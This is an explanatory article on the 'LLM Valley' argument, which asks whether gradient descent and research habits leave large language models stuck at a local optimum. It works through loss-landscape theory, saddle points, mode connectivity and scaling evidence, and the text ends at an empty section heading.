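# Whether the scaling of large language models will stall, and the "LLM Valley" argument about local optima

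## What the "LLM Valley" argument says

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers have made these models more capable largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more text with more computing power. Few people deny that scaling has worked so far. The dispute is over whether it can keep working until the models match people at general intellectual work.

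"LLM Valley" is a name for the pessimistic view that language models are a local optimum. The analogy is to walkers in fog who want to reach the lowest point of a hilly country and only ever step downhill. They will end up on the floor of some valley and stay there, because every step leads up again, even if a far deeper valley lies just over the ridge. On this view, language models improved quickly at first, but only small improvements remain within reach of current methods, and general human ability would require a different approach.

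Forecasts that progress would flatten predate the LLM Valley argument. In Fortune (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dated his own forecast to a March 2022 article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In November 2024, The Japan Times (2024) described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that the breakthroughs from large models might be slowing. The LLM Valley argument adds two mechanisms, one in the mathematics of training and one in the behaviour of researchers and investors. Knowing roughly how developers build an LLM helps to tell them apart.

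### How developers build a language model

An LLM is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online magazine Transformer. Most LLMs use a 2017 network design called the transformer. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts tokens into lists of numbers and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, as IBM explains in its introduction to LLMs.

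Training needs a measure of how bad those probabilities are. Take a real text, look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute −ln p. If the model gave the true token a probability of one half, the result is 0.69; if it gave it one in a hundred, the result is 4.6, a much bigger surprise. The average over all N tokens is the loss:

L(w) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(true token | the tokens before it)

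Here w stands for all the weights together. The loss depends on w, and training is a search for weights that make the loss low.

The search method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Then every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L

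The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the loss is L = (w₁ − 3)² + 2(w₂ + 1)², which is 11 at the start. The slopes are 2(w₁ − 3) = −6 and 4(w₂ + 1) = 4. With η = 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and −0.4, and the loss drops to 6.48. A second step takes them to 1.08 and −0.64, with a loss of about 3.95. Further steps approach the lowest point, at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. A real training run does the same with billions of weights, but it estimates the slopes from a batch of text instead of the whole collection, which makes the steps somewhat noisy. The worry about valleys arises because the rule uses only the slope at the current point, not the shape of the landscape further away.

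Pretraining, the first stage, applies this procedure to enormous amounts of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the updates make successful attempts more likely. Simon Willison (2025), in *2025: The year in LLMs*, dates its arrival to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and notes that nearly every other major laboratory followed during 2025. These later stages still adjust the weights by small steps along a gradient, but they optimize a different number.

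After that, the developers freeze the weights. They can still use more computing power each time the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. This is called inference scaling, and it does not change the weights.

### Local and global optima

A curve with a single weight shows what it would mean to get stuck. Let

L(w) = 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27

The slope of this curve is 12w(w − 1)(w − 3), so it is flat at three places: a shallow dip at w = 0, where the loss is 27, a ridge at w = 1, where it is 32, and a deep dip at w = 3, where it is 0. If gradient descent starts at w = 0.5, the slope is +7.5, so the weight decreases towards 0 and settles there. If it starts at w = 1.5, the slope is −13.5, so the weight increases and settles at 3. The shallow dip is a local optimum, a point that no small change improves although a better one exists further away.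 The deep dip is the global optimum. Small steps starting below w = 1 never reach it, though a large or noisy enough step might jump across the ridge.

A model with a hundred billion weights can move in vastly more directions than the two available with a single weight, and a point that looks like a valley floor along some of them may slope downwards along others. This is called a saddle point, and training need not get stuck there permanently. The word "valley" can also be misleading. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the landscape of LLM training as a river valley, with steep sides and a river running downhill along the bottom, so a model in that sort of valley can still improve by following the river.

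### The optimiser version

Read literally, the argument is about the weights. Draschner (2025), in *Risk of LLMs Getting Stuck in Local Optima*, gives the practical reason to care: a training run costs millions, and a run that ended in a poor optimum would waste the money. Written out in full, with the heading under which the evidence on each premise appears, the argument goes like this:

1. Gradient descent makes only small downhill changes, so it comes to rest in a low spot near its path. (True more or less by definition, apart from the noise.)
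2. The landscape of a large model is full of low spots much worse than the best one, and training ends in them. (*Does gradient descent trap a model in a poor local optimum?*)
3. Larger models and more data do not open a way out, so the loss stops falling. (*How error falls as models and training data grow*)
4. Reinforcement learning starts from the trapped weights and moves them only a little, and longer reasoning does not move them at all, so neither makes up for the trap. (*What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add*)

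Conclusion: LLMs stop improving well short of general human ability.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the local minima are bad ones. Draschner reviewed the research with this worry and was fairly reassured, because the huge number of dimensions makes bad minima rarer and because many of the optima that training finds are connected. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) describes something closer to the worry, errors that form early in training and then persist. But the argument requires a model's average loss to stop falling, and it can keep falling while particular errors persist.

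Even if every training run ended in a local optimum, successive models could still get better. The loss landscape depends on the model, the training text and the definition of the loss. When a developer builds the next model with more weights, other data or another training goal, the search begins on a new landscape. For the argument's conclusion to follow, the optima would have to be poor in the same way each time, however developers changed the set-up.

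Loss on next-word prediction is also only a proxy for what people care about, such as whether a model can run a laboratory. A model might reach the lowest possible loss without gaining that ability, or might gain it at a middling local optimum.

### The research-field version

In the other reading, the walkers are researchers and the people who pay them, and they move through the space of possible AI systems rather than the space of weights. Each step is a new model or training method, and LLMs are the valley they have all walked into.

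1. Researchers and investors look for better AI mostly by improving the best systems they have, which are LLMs. (*Has AI research settled too early on language models?*)
2. The improvements within reach, from more computing power and data to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, will give out before LLMs reach general human ability. (*Can computing power, data and efficiency keep growing?*, *What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add* and *What measurements of capability show*)
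3. Some other kind of system could get there, but its early versions would do worse than existing LLMs. (*Has AI research settled too early on language models?*)
4. Too few people will back the worse system for long enough to make it better, and LLMs will not speed up research enough to find a way across. (*Has AI research settled too early on language models?* and *How far AI systems speed up AI research*)

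Conclusion: AI progress flattens short of general human ability, and stays flat until somebody crosses the ridge.

This version could be true even if the optimiser version is false, because training might find almost the best weights an LLM can have and the best LLM might still fall short. The remedy also differs, since researchers in a trapped field need a different kind of machine rather than the better optimiser that would help if training were trapped.

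The field version has the better-known supporters, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has declared the age of scaling over. Transformer summarizes their dispute with the scalers fairly: scaling still works, there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop working, and most of the doubters are convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient that training on text cannot supply.

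There is some data to support the opening premise that research crowds around whatever is winning. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) reports on an October 2026 preprint by Beichen Lu and four co-authors, who examined computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. Their results suggest that a major AI breakthrough draws attention to the successful approach and reduces the variety of ideas available for the next breakthrough. The article notes that this is a hypothesis about how science works, not evidence that transformers have reached a technical ceiling.

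The premise about money looks weaker. Several of the doubters have left large AI companies to build alternatives, and the title of Transformer's article puts the sums in the billions. If people are already leaving the valley with funding, the field is not very trapped. For the premise to hold, these efforts would have to be too small, or the people behind them too impatient, which is harder to show.

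The analogy is also imperfect because gradient descent can only step downhill, while researchers can reason about a very different design and start building it without first building a series of steadily better machines. Researchers stay close to LLMs because of money and habit, both of which can change in a year.

Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, uses a different analogy for the premise that LLM improvements will run out. People can build taller and taller towers, each a real advance on the last, but they need rockets to reach the moon. Carlini used to think AI might be like this, and the field's history gives some reason to think so. Marvin Minsky wrongly predicted in the 1970s that a machine would have average human intelligence within eight years, and the expert systems in which researchers later put their hopes also failed. Carlini gave up the view because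 physical laws explain why a tower can't reach the moon, while nobody has found a comparable law for language models. The lack of such a law doesn't prove that LLMs will get there, but without one the tower analogy restates the pessimist's premise and doesn't support it.

### Stopping, slowing, and leaving something out

"Flattens" can mean three different things. In a stall, capability stops or nearly stops rising even though the resources going in keep growing. In a slowdown, capability still rises, but at a lower rate than before. In a permanent gap, LLMs keep improving, perhaps quickly, but never acquire some ability that general human intelligence requires.

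Writers often mix claims about a stall with claims about a gap. In his 2022 headline, Marcus announced a wall, which sounds like a stall. But in the passage he later singled out as central, he complained that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension". That is a claim about a gap, and a model could keep scoring higher for years without refuting it. The "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also combines technical limits with AI that is useful but stays narrow.

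Government forecasters have been more careful. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has separate scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. None of the three technological trajectories in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a stall. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.

Few people expect an outright stall, even among those who worry about one. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but Bengio called stalling a minority scenario in the same interview.

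A claim that progress is slowing needs a baseline for comparison. The reports of late 2024 came two months after o1 had opened up reinforcement learning as a new source of gains, so disappointment with pretraining did not show that overall progress was slowing. And some people who sound like pessimists only expect progress to take longer than their opponents do, without predicting a ceiling. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at more than 50%. Yet Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store within a year.

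The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the clearest statement of the permanent gap in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that LLMs, and usually a broader category of systems, will plateau before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. He counts himself as one. He wrote that people hold this view for one of two main reasons. Some argue on theoretical grounds that LLMs are not built in the right way to do what transformative AI would have to do. Others argue on empirical grounds, extrapolating from unimpressive present models, that the world will run out of data or computing power before LLMs get far enough. In a footnote, he allowed a weaker form of the view, in which LLMs keep improving, but so slowly that another approach reaches transformative AI first.

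In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He observed that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no chess engine will take over the world. On an exam that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, Stockfish would level off at 50%, however much its chess improved. He now describes the position as the belief that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter a great deal. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a different, "brain-like" kind of AI. Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case*, also expects continued progress but thinks no known approach is sufficient for general intelligence.

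This is the hardest form of the argument to refute, partly because it is hard to test. Rising test scores are direct evidence against a stall, but they count against a permanent gap only if the tests measure the missing ability, so someone has to name it. Byrnes declines to set out his theoretical case in public because he fears that correct ideas about what LLMs lack would help others build dangerous AI sooner. His reasons may be good, but readers cannot check an argument he has not published, whereas anyone with figures for chips, electricity and text can check the empirical case.

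It also matters whether models lack an ability temporarily or permanently. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic capabilities for learning and that this limits their usefulness at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

Even a permanent gap in LLMs would be little evidence about when some other system might close it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) challenges the inference from "LLMs need a new paradigm" to "general AI is far away", and considers how much of a new paradigm would be needed. It lists six landmark discoveries that led to present models, beginning with the neural networks of the 1950s. Three date from 2017 or later: the transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning at answer time. Byrnes, who expects LLMs to plateau, reaches much the same conclusion.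 He thinks ten or twenty years is more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up a technique that does not yet exist.

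## Does gradient descent trap a model in a poor local optimum?

The fear that training ends in bad local minima was once reasonable. According to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), the small networks that researchers trained in the late 1980s and early 1990s often converged badly, and neural networks got a reputation for being unreliable. With larger networks, however, separate training runs ended at different weights but performed about equally well, and much of the theory began as an attempt to explain why.

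### Minima, saddle points and the Hessian

A point with zero slope can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, and identifying which requires the curvature as well as the gradient. The second derivative of the earlier curve, 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27, is 36w² − 96w + 36. It equals 36 at the shallow dip (w = 0), −24 at the ridge (w = 1) and 72 at the deep dip (w = 3). A positive value means that the curve bends upwards on both sides.

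A model with n weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights. The n × n table of them is the Hessian:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Every such table has n directions at right angles to each other, the eigenvectors, along which the surface simply bends up or down. Each eigenvector comes with a number, its eigenvalue λ, which gives the sign and strength of the bend. If the weights move from a flat point w* by a distance vᵢ along each eigenvector, the loss becomes approximately

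L(w*) + ½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λₙvₙ²)

When all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. When some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and the loss falls in the directions with negative eigenvalues.

Gradient descent escapes saddle points, but it can take a long time. For example, L = 5x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and −2. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes x to 0, while y grows by 20% with every step and passes 1 after 38 steps. If the negative eigenvalue were −0.02 instead, the same escape would take about 3,500 steps. The loss would barely change for most of them, so training would appear to have reached a minimum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*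 (Dauphin et al., 2014) argued that plateaus of this kind were the real obstacle in training large networks, and that people had mistaken them for local minima.

### How rare are bad minima?

The quickest argument against bad minima assumes that each eigenvalue is independently equally likely to be positive or negative. A flat point is a minimum only if all n eigenvalues are positive, so the probability would be 2⁻ⁿ. That is 1/4 for two weights, about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 weights, and about 10^(−30 billion) for a hundred billion weights.

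The conclusion is roughly right, but the argument is bad. Taken literally, it would rule out good minima as well as bad ones, yet a loss that has a lowest point cannot have a negative eigenvalue there. The argument also treats the signs of the eigenvalues as independent coin flips, when all the eigenvalues come from one matrix. In a random matrix they tend to repel each other, which makes it even rarer for all of them to be positive. For two weights, the probability is about 15% in the standard random-matrix model, compared with 25% for coin flips. The more important problem is that the odds depend on the loss. Flat points where the loss is high have many downhill directions, while those near the lowest loss have few or none.

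In random-matrix theory, the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix have a semicircular distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative. The physicists Bray and Dean, whose work Dauphin and colleagues built on, found that the eigenvalues at a flat point of a random function in many dimensions follow the same semicircle, except that it shifts with the loss. At high loss the semicircle sits to the left, and many eigenvalues are negative. As the loss falls it moves right, until at the global minimum every eigenvalue is positive. So nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible, and a flat point with much higher loss is almost certainly a saddle.

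A neural network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the predictions for random functions also hold for networks. They trained a small network on shrunken versions of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They located flat points with Newton's method, which tends to converge to saddle points. This is usually a drawback, but it was useful here. As predicted, the flat points with higher error had a larger share of negative eigenvalues. The predicted semicircle fitted less well, because far too many eigenvalues lay near zero, which indicates plateaus in the loss.

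Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the picture for networks with many layers. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a network's loss has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms point in disordered directions. Mathematicians had already worked out where the flat points of a large spin glass lie. Per dimension, with H layers, there is a threshold at

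−E∞ = −2√((H − 1)/H)

Above the threshold energy, practically every flat point is a saddle with many ways down. The local minima lie in a band between the threshold and the lowest energy. For H = 3, the threshold is −1.633 and the lowest energy is about −1.657, so the worst minimum that training is likely to meet is within about 1.5% of the best. Gradient descent does get stuck near the threshold in this model, and finding the global minimum from there would take exponentially long. As in the "LLM Valley" argument, training ends in one valley among many, but the valley floors are all at about the same height.

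Those assumptions are hard to believe. The derivation gives each path through the network its own independent random input, although real paths share inputs, and makes every path equally likely to be active regardless of the image. The team acknowledges that the assumptions may be unrealistic, so its experiments are stronger evidence. It trained 1,000 networks on a reduced version of MNIST, each with a single hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units and a different random start. Small networks often ended in poor minima. As the layer grew, the results became more similar and the poor ones disappeared. Yann LeCun co-wrote the paper, and his later criticism of LLMs is about the kind of system they are, not the optimiser.

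### Guarantees for very wide networks

Around 2018, theorists began trying to replace the analogy with proofs. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training loss in a reasonable number of steps, provided that the training examples differ from one another and every layer is wide enough. Intuitively, no single weight in an extremely wide network has to move far. Over such short distances, the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and for a linear model every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum.

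Earlier proofs required networks too wide to build. Zou and Gu (2019), who relaxed the requirement in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give n²⁴ as an example of the widths those proofs needed for n training examples. For ten examples, that is 10²⁴ units in each layer. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) reduced the requirement to a practical size in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, where the number of parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. They also proved that this requirement can't be reduced by more than a logarithmic factor.

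Language models don't meet even this condition. The largest model in the river-valley experiments of Wen and colleagues had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained to predict 200 billion tokens. A perfect fit to the training text would also be the wrong goal, because it would mean reciting the text. The theorems matter historically because they showed that a non-convex landscape need not trap gradient descent, but they give no guarantee about any LLM.

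### Paths between separately trained networks

If separate training runs ended in separate valleys, the loss would rise somewhere along every path between them. In 2018, two groups searched for paths along which the loss stays low.

Straight lines do not work. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and evaluated the networks in between. Halfway between two copies of VGG-16, an image network, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, which is what guessing among ten categories would give. Then they allowed the line one bend. With the trained networks w₁ and w₂ as fixed ends and θ as the bend, the route is

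φ(t) = 2(tθ + (½ − t)w₁) for t up to ½, and 2((t − ½)w₂ + (1 − t)θ) after that

The algorithm picks a random point on the route, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves θ a little to lower the loss. After many repetitions, the loss and the test error were almost constant from one network to the other. The route was not unique. For the same pair of VGG-16 networks, the team found two bends 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were 50 units apart.

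Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) found the same thing independently in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Their method, borrowed from molecular physics, places a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones. It then adjusts each intermediate network to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain, until the chain settles into the path with the lowest peak loss it can find. They connected ten networks of each design. The networks were distinct solutions, since the deeper ones shared at most 70% of their mistakes. An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

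| Network and image set | Training loss at the ends | Highest on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer CNN-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

The loss does rise along these paths. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 it rises sevenfold, though it stays far below that of an untrained network. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima are better described as points in a single connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

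They explain it by spare capacity. Suppose two hidden units do different jobs, and in a second network the same two units have swapped jobs. Without a spare unit, any gradual change from one arrangement to the other leaves one of the jobs undone at some point. With a spare unit, the swap is easy. The spare does the second unit's job while the second unit learns the first unit's job, and then the first unit takes over from the spare. Swaps like this also account for many of the apparent minima. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings that all compute the same function, each at a different point in the landscape.

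The experiments connect solutions that training found, so they would not reveal a far better solution that training never finds. This hardly matters for the image networks, because the loss cannot go below zero and the best ones had already reached 0.0005. We can't rule out a far better solution for language models in the same way, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows exactly how low the loss could go.

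*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) later reported straight paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained GPT-2 models, after allowing for reorderings and some subtler symmetries. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), making networks wide enough can have the same effect without reordering. But *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) points out that straight-line connections sometimes fail for language models, and that the unconnected models then generalize differently.

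### Rivers and budgets

The best-developed account of the loss landscape in language-model pretraining came from a practical puzzle about learning rates. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. An alternative schedule keeps it high for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. With this schedule, the loss stays disappointingly high for a long time and then falls sharply.

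Wen and colleagues explain the plunge with their river valley. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, the one with the smallest eigenvalue. Their simplest example is L = γx₁²/2 − x₂, which has steep banks in the x₁ direction and drops steadily along x₂ forever. It contains no minimum at all. Each step of gradient descent carries the weights downstream by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, and the noise in the gradient throws them up the banks. In the simplified case of a straight river, the noise adds about

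(d − 1)ησ²/2

to the loss, where d is the number of weights and σ the strength of the noise. A high learning rate therefore makes fast progress that the loss curve hides. Cutting it to a tenth takes away nine tenths of the added loss, and the progress shows.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After training at a constant learning rate, they measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 billion tokens and those at 25 billion. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two points lay on opposite sides of a valley. Then they went back to the weights at 20 billion tokens and trained on the last 5 billion with a falling learning rate. The loss decreased smoothly along the line from those weights to the new final ones.

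Wen and colleagues suggest that the banks come from open-ended choices in the text and the river from predictable facts. In an artificial language of cities and their residents' names, they proved that the landscape's sharpness for each city at the minimum equals 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of the names. The sharpness is 0.18 for a city where 90% of people are called Ken and 10% Bob, and 0.66 for one with three names at 30%, 40% and 30%. The theory assumes that a river exists, and the largest test used 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Still, one run with a learning-rate schedule based on the theory came within 0.006 of the loss of separately tuned cosine runs at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens.

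A training curve can therefore flatten before the model reaches a minimum, either because a high learning rate hides progress or because the schedule has shrunk the steps almost to nothing.

In fact large pretraining runs normally end because the money is spent. The cosine schedule requires developers to fix the number of steps before they begin, and when the last step is done they stop, with the loss still falling. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) put numbers on this in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They found that a language model's loss falls quickly at first, slows abruptly, and then follows a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

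L(T) = L_d × (t_d/T)^r

The slowdown happens at step t_d, when the loss is L_d, and r measures how fast the loss falls afterwards. For the open model OLMo-7B, r was 0.053 and the final loss was 2.03. At that rate, doubling the number of steps would lower the loss to about 1.96.

This model still improves with every doubling of training steps, which would not happen if it were at a local minimum. For a developer with a fixed budget, a 3.6% improvement for twice the work may be little better than none. The developer stops training because the same computing power would achieve more in a larger model. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size and data, are partly meant to help developers make that choice.

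### Better models close by

A model at the exact minimum of its pretraining loss can still be surrounded by models that are better on particular tasks. Suppose one weight w is used for two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their average, w² + 1, is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1, above its minimum of 0. Moving to w = 0.1 lowers the first task's loss to 0.81 but raises the second's to 1.21.

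Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found this situation in real language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, made up to 1,000 copies of each, and added a little random noise to every weight in each copy. They counted how many copies did better than the original on reasoning tasks. Almost no copies of the small models did. The share rose steadily with model size, whether they counted any gain or only gains of several points. Most of the improved copies were specialists. A copy that did better at arithmetic often did worse at chemistry or story-writing, and the specialists were more varied among copies of larger models.

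This makes a very simple training method possible, which is to make a few thousand randomly altered copies of a model, keep the best 50, and have them vote on each answer. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. With 2,000 copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the procedure took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors and reached 70% on Countdown, a number puzzle. The comparison somewhat favors this method because it uses 50 votes per answer. When the standard methods also used 50 votes, they reached about 79% on the same puzzle.

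Some of the gains also come only from better formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model ended at 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 came from solving problems the original model had got wrong. Those 12.3 points are still a large gain for a method that only makes random changes to the weights and tests the results.

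The result counts against a strict trap, since larger models have more ways to improve close by. The broader pessimistic view could still be right, because these nearby improvements may run out. Gan and Isola saw the benefit of extra guesses level off, and they suggest that going further may require a search well outside the thicket. Pretraining also has to reach the right neighbourhood first, since the method failed completely on untrained models and had no effect on GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters.

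### Small models do get stuck

The example of one weight serving two tasks also shows how a model can run out of improvements. At w = 0, any change to w that helps one task hurts the other at least as much. Small language models end up in a similar position.

Small language models sometimes get worse late in training and then plateau, which researchers call saturation. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) attribute this to a bottleneck at the model's output. At each position, the model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list is too short, the scores cannot vary independently enough to match the true probabilities. The problem tended to appear when the list had fewer than about 1,000 numbers.

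In *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024) studied the same saturation by analysing the gradient. They split the gradient into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others. As training goes on, the two parts increasingly oppose each other, so progress on one undoes progress on the other. This opposition, which they call gradient dissent, became total at about the time the smaller models saturated.

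In the 2025 follow-up Mircea and colleagues extended the idea from parts of the gradient to individual tokens, training models with between 14 and 472 million parameters. They measured how much the changes in the tokens' losses cancel out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

If one token's loss falls by 0.5 and another's rises by 0.4, D is about 0.89, meaning that about 89% of the total change cancels out. Around the abrupt slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cut the overall improvement tenfold. The tokens' losses were still changing by about two thirds as much as before, but the increases now nearly offset the decreases.

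This is the training evidence closest to what the LLM Valley argument describes, but the effect gets milder as models grow. The 14-million-parameter model slowed down at a loss of 4.05 and finished at 3.88. OLMo-7B slowed down at 2.64 and finished at 2.03, and its rate of improvement after the slowdown was four times as high. The toy example suggests why, since both losses can go to zero if each task has its own weight. So the third premise of the optimiser version, that larger models provide no way out, fails for the one kind of trap that researchers have measured in language models.

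Bad settings can also make training fail at any model size. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (Munich Center for Machine Learning, 2026) describes experiments that pushed the learning rate as high as it would go. Some runs entered an extremely flat region very early and learned almost nothing, with accuracy close to guessing. These runs were trapped, but the failure was easy to notice, and changing the settings to cap the largest steps fixed it.

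### Equal loss, different abilities

A better objection is that training does find low loss, but a model can reach low loss in good or bad ways. Two models might predict text equally well even though one has learned the general rule and the other has learned many special cases.

There is evidence that models with equal loss can still differ. Wen and colleagues trained 0.6-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens with two different learning-rate schedules and got similar losses. When they trained the models on another 50 billion tokens, the ones that had spent most of the first half at a high learning rate did consistently better. In the MNIST experiments of Choromanska and colleagues, training loss was a weaker predictor of test loss in larger networks, with the correlation falling from 0.76 for networks with 25 hidden units to 0.41 for those with 500.

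The most ambitious version of the objection is *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern. It starts from puzzles such as why people make fewer baffling mistakes than LLMs, even though they learn from far less text and remember far less of it. Gwern guesses that gradient descent takes an LLM to the nearest good minimum, where the model has memorized its data and picked up many statistical shortcuts. Solutions that capture the true underlying rules would lie in a distant part of the loss landscape, which ordinary training reaches slowly if at all.

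Gwern's example of this is grokking. A small network trained on simple arithmetic first memorizes the answers, so it has zero training error but fails on new problems. If training continues long enough, with steady pressure towards small weights, the network sometimes moves to a different region, where the training error is still about zero but the weights carry out a method that also works on new problems. Gwern proposes forcing a similar jump in language models by training an enormous model, with perhaps 10 to 100 trillion parameters, on a small and very varied collection of about a hundred million words. The learning rate would repeatedly swing up to high values to "catapult" the model out of its current minimum, then fall so that the model could settle into a better one.

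Gwern labels the proposal speculative, and no one has run the full experiment. The analogy with grokking also has a problem. In grokking, the network sees the same few examples over and over, so it can bring its training error to zero by memorizing them. A pretraining run goes through much of its text only once or a few times, and memorizing one page does little to help the model predict a page it has never seen. That puts at least some pressure on the model to find general rules from the beginning. The essay's examples of clumsy arithmetic come from models of about GPT-4's generation, so they are old evidence about where training ends up. Gwern also does not expect ordinary training to be stuck for good, since enough unusual examples might eventually force a model into the right form, but argues mainly that this is a wasteful way to get there.

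The idea can at least be tested on a small scale. Gwern suggests checking whether a catapulted model improves faster with more training than an ordinary one on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems. The catapulted model might start out worse, but if it improved fast enough to overtake the ordinary one, that would be good evidence that standard training settles in a poor local optimum.

### A bad minimum or the wrong loss

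An LLM might fail at something important because training left it in a bad local minimum. In that case, other weights would give the same model a clearly lower loss on the same text, and a better optimiser would find them. The LLM might also fail because the loss is a poor proxy for the ability, in which case a better optimiser would not help.

The average loss gives every token the same weight, but people care about some tokens more than others. For example, the correctness of a 1,000-token proof might depend on a single token. Raising that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the average loss by about 0.0007, while multiplying every token's probability by 1.001 lowers it by 0.001. The second change lowers the loss more, even though only the first makes the proof much more likely to be correct.

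*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* supports the same conclusion by noting that even GPT-2, a tiny model by later standards, already seems to predict the next token better than people do. GPT-2 was therefore not behind people on the quantity its training minimized, yet people remained far better at almost everything else. Gwern suspects that people do better on the tokens that matter.

Developers can fix a wrong loss by changing it, as they do when they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One doubt about this method is whether it narrows the range of answers a model will try, but that doubt concerns a different loss landscape.

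## How error falls as models and training data grow

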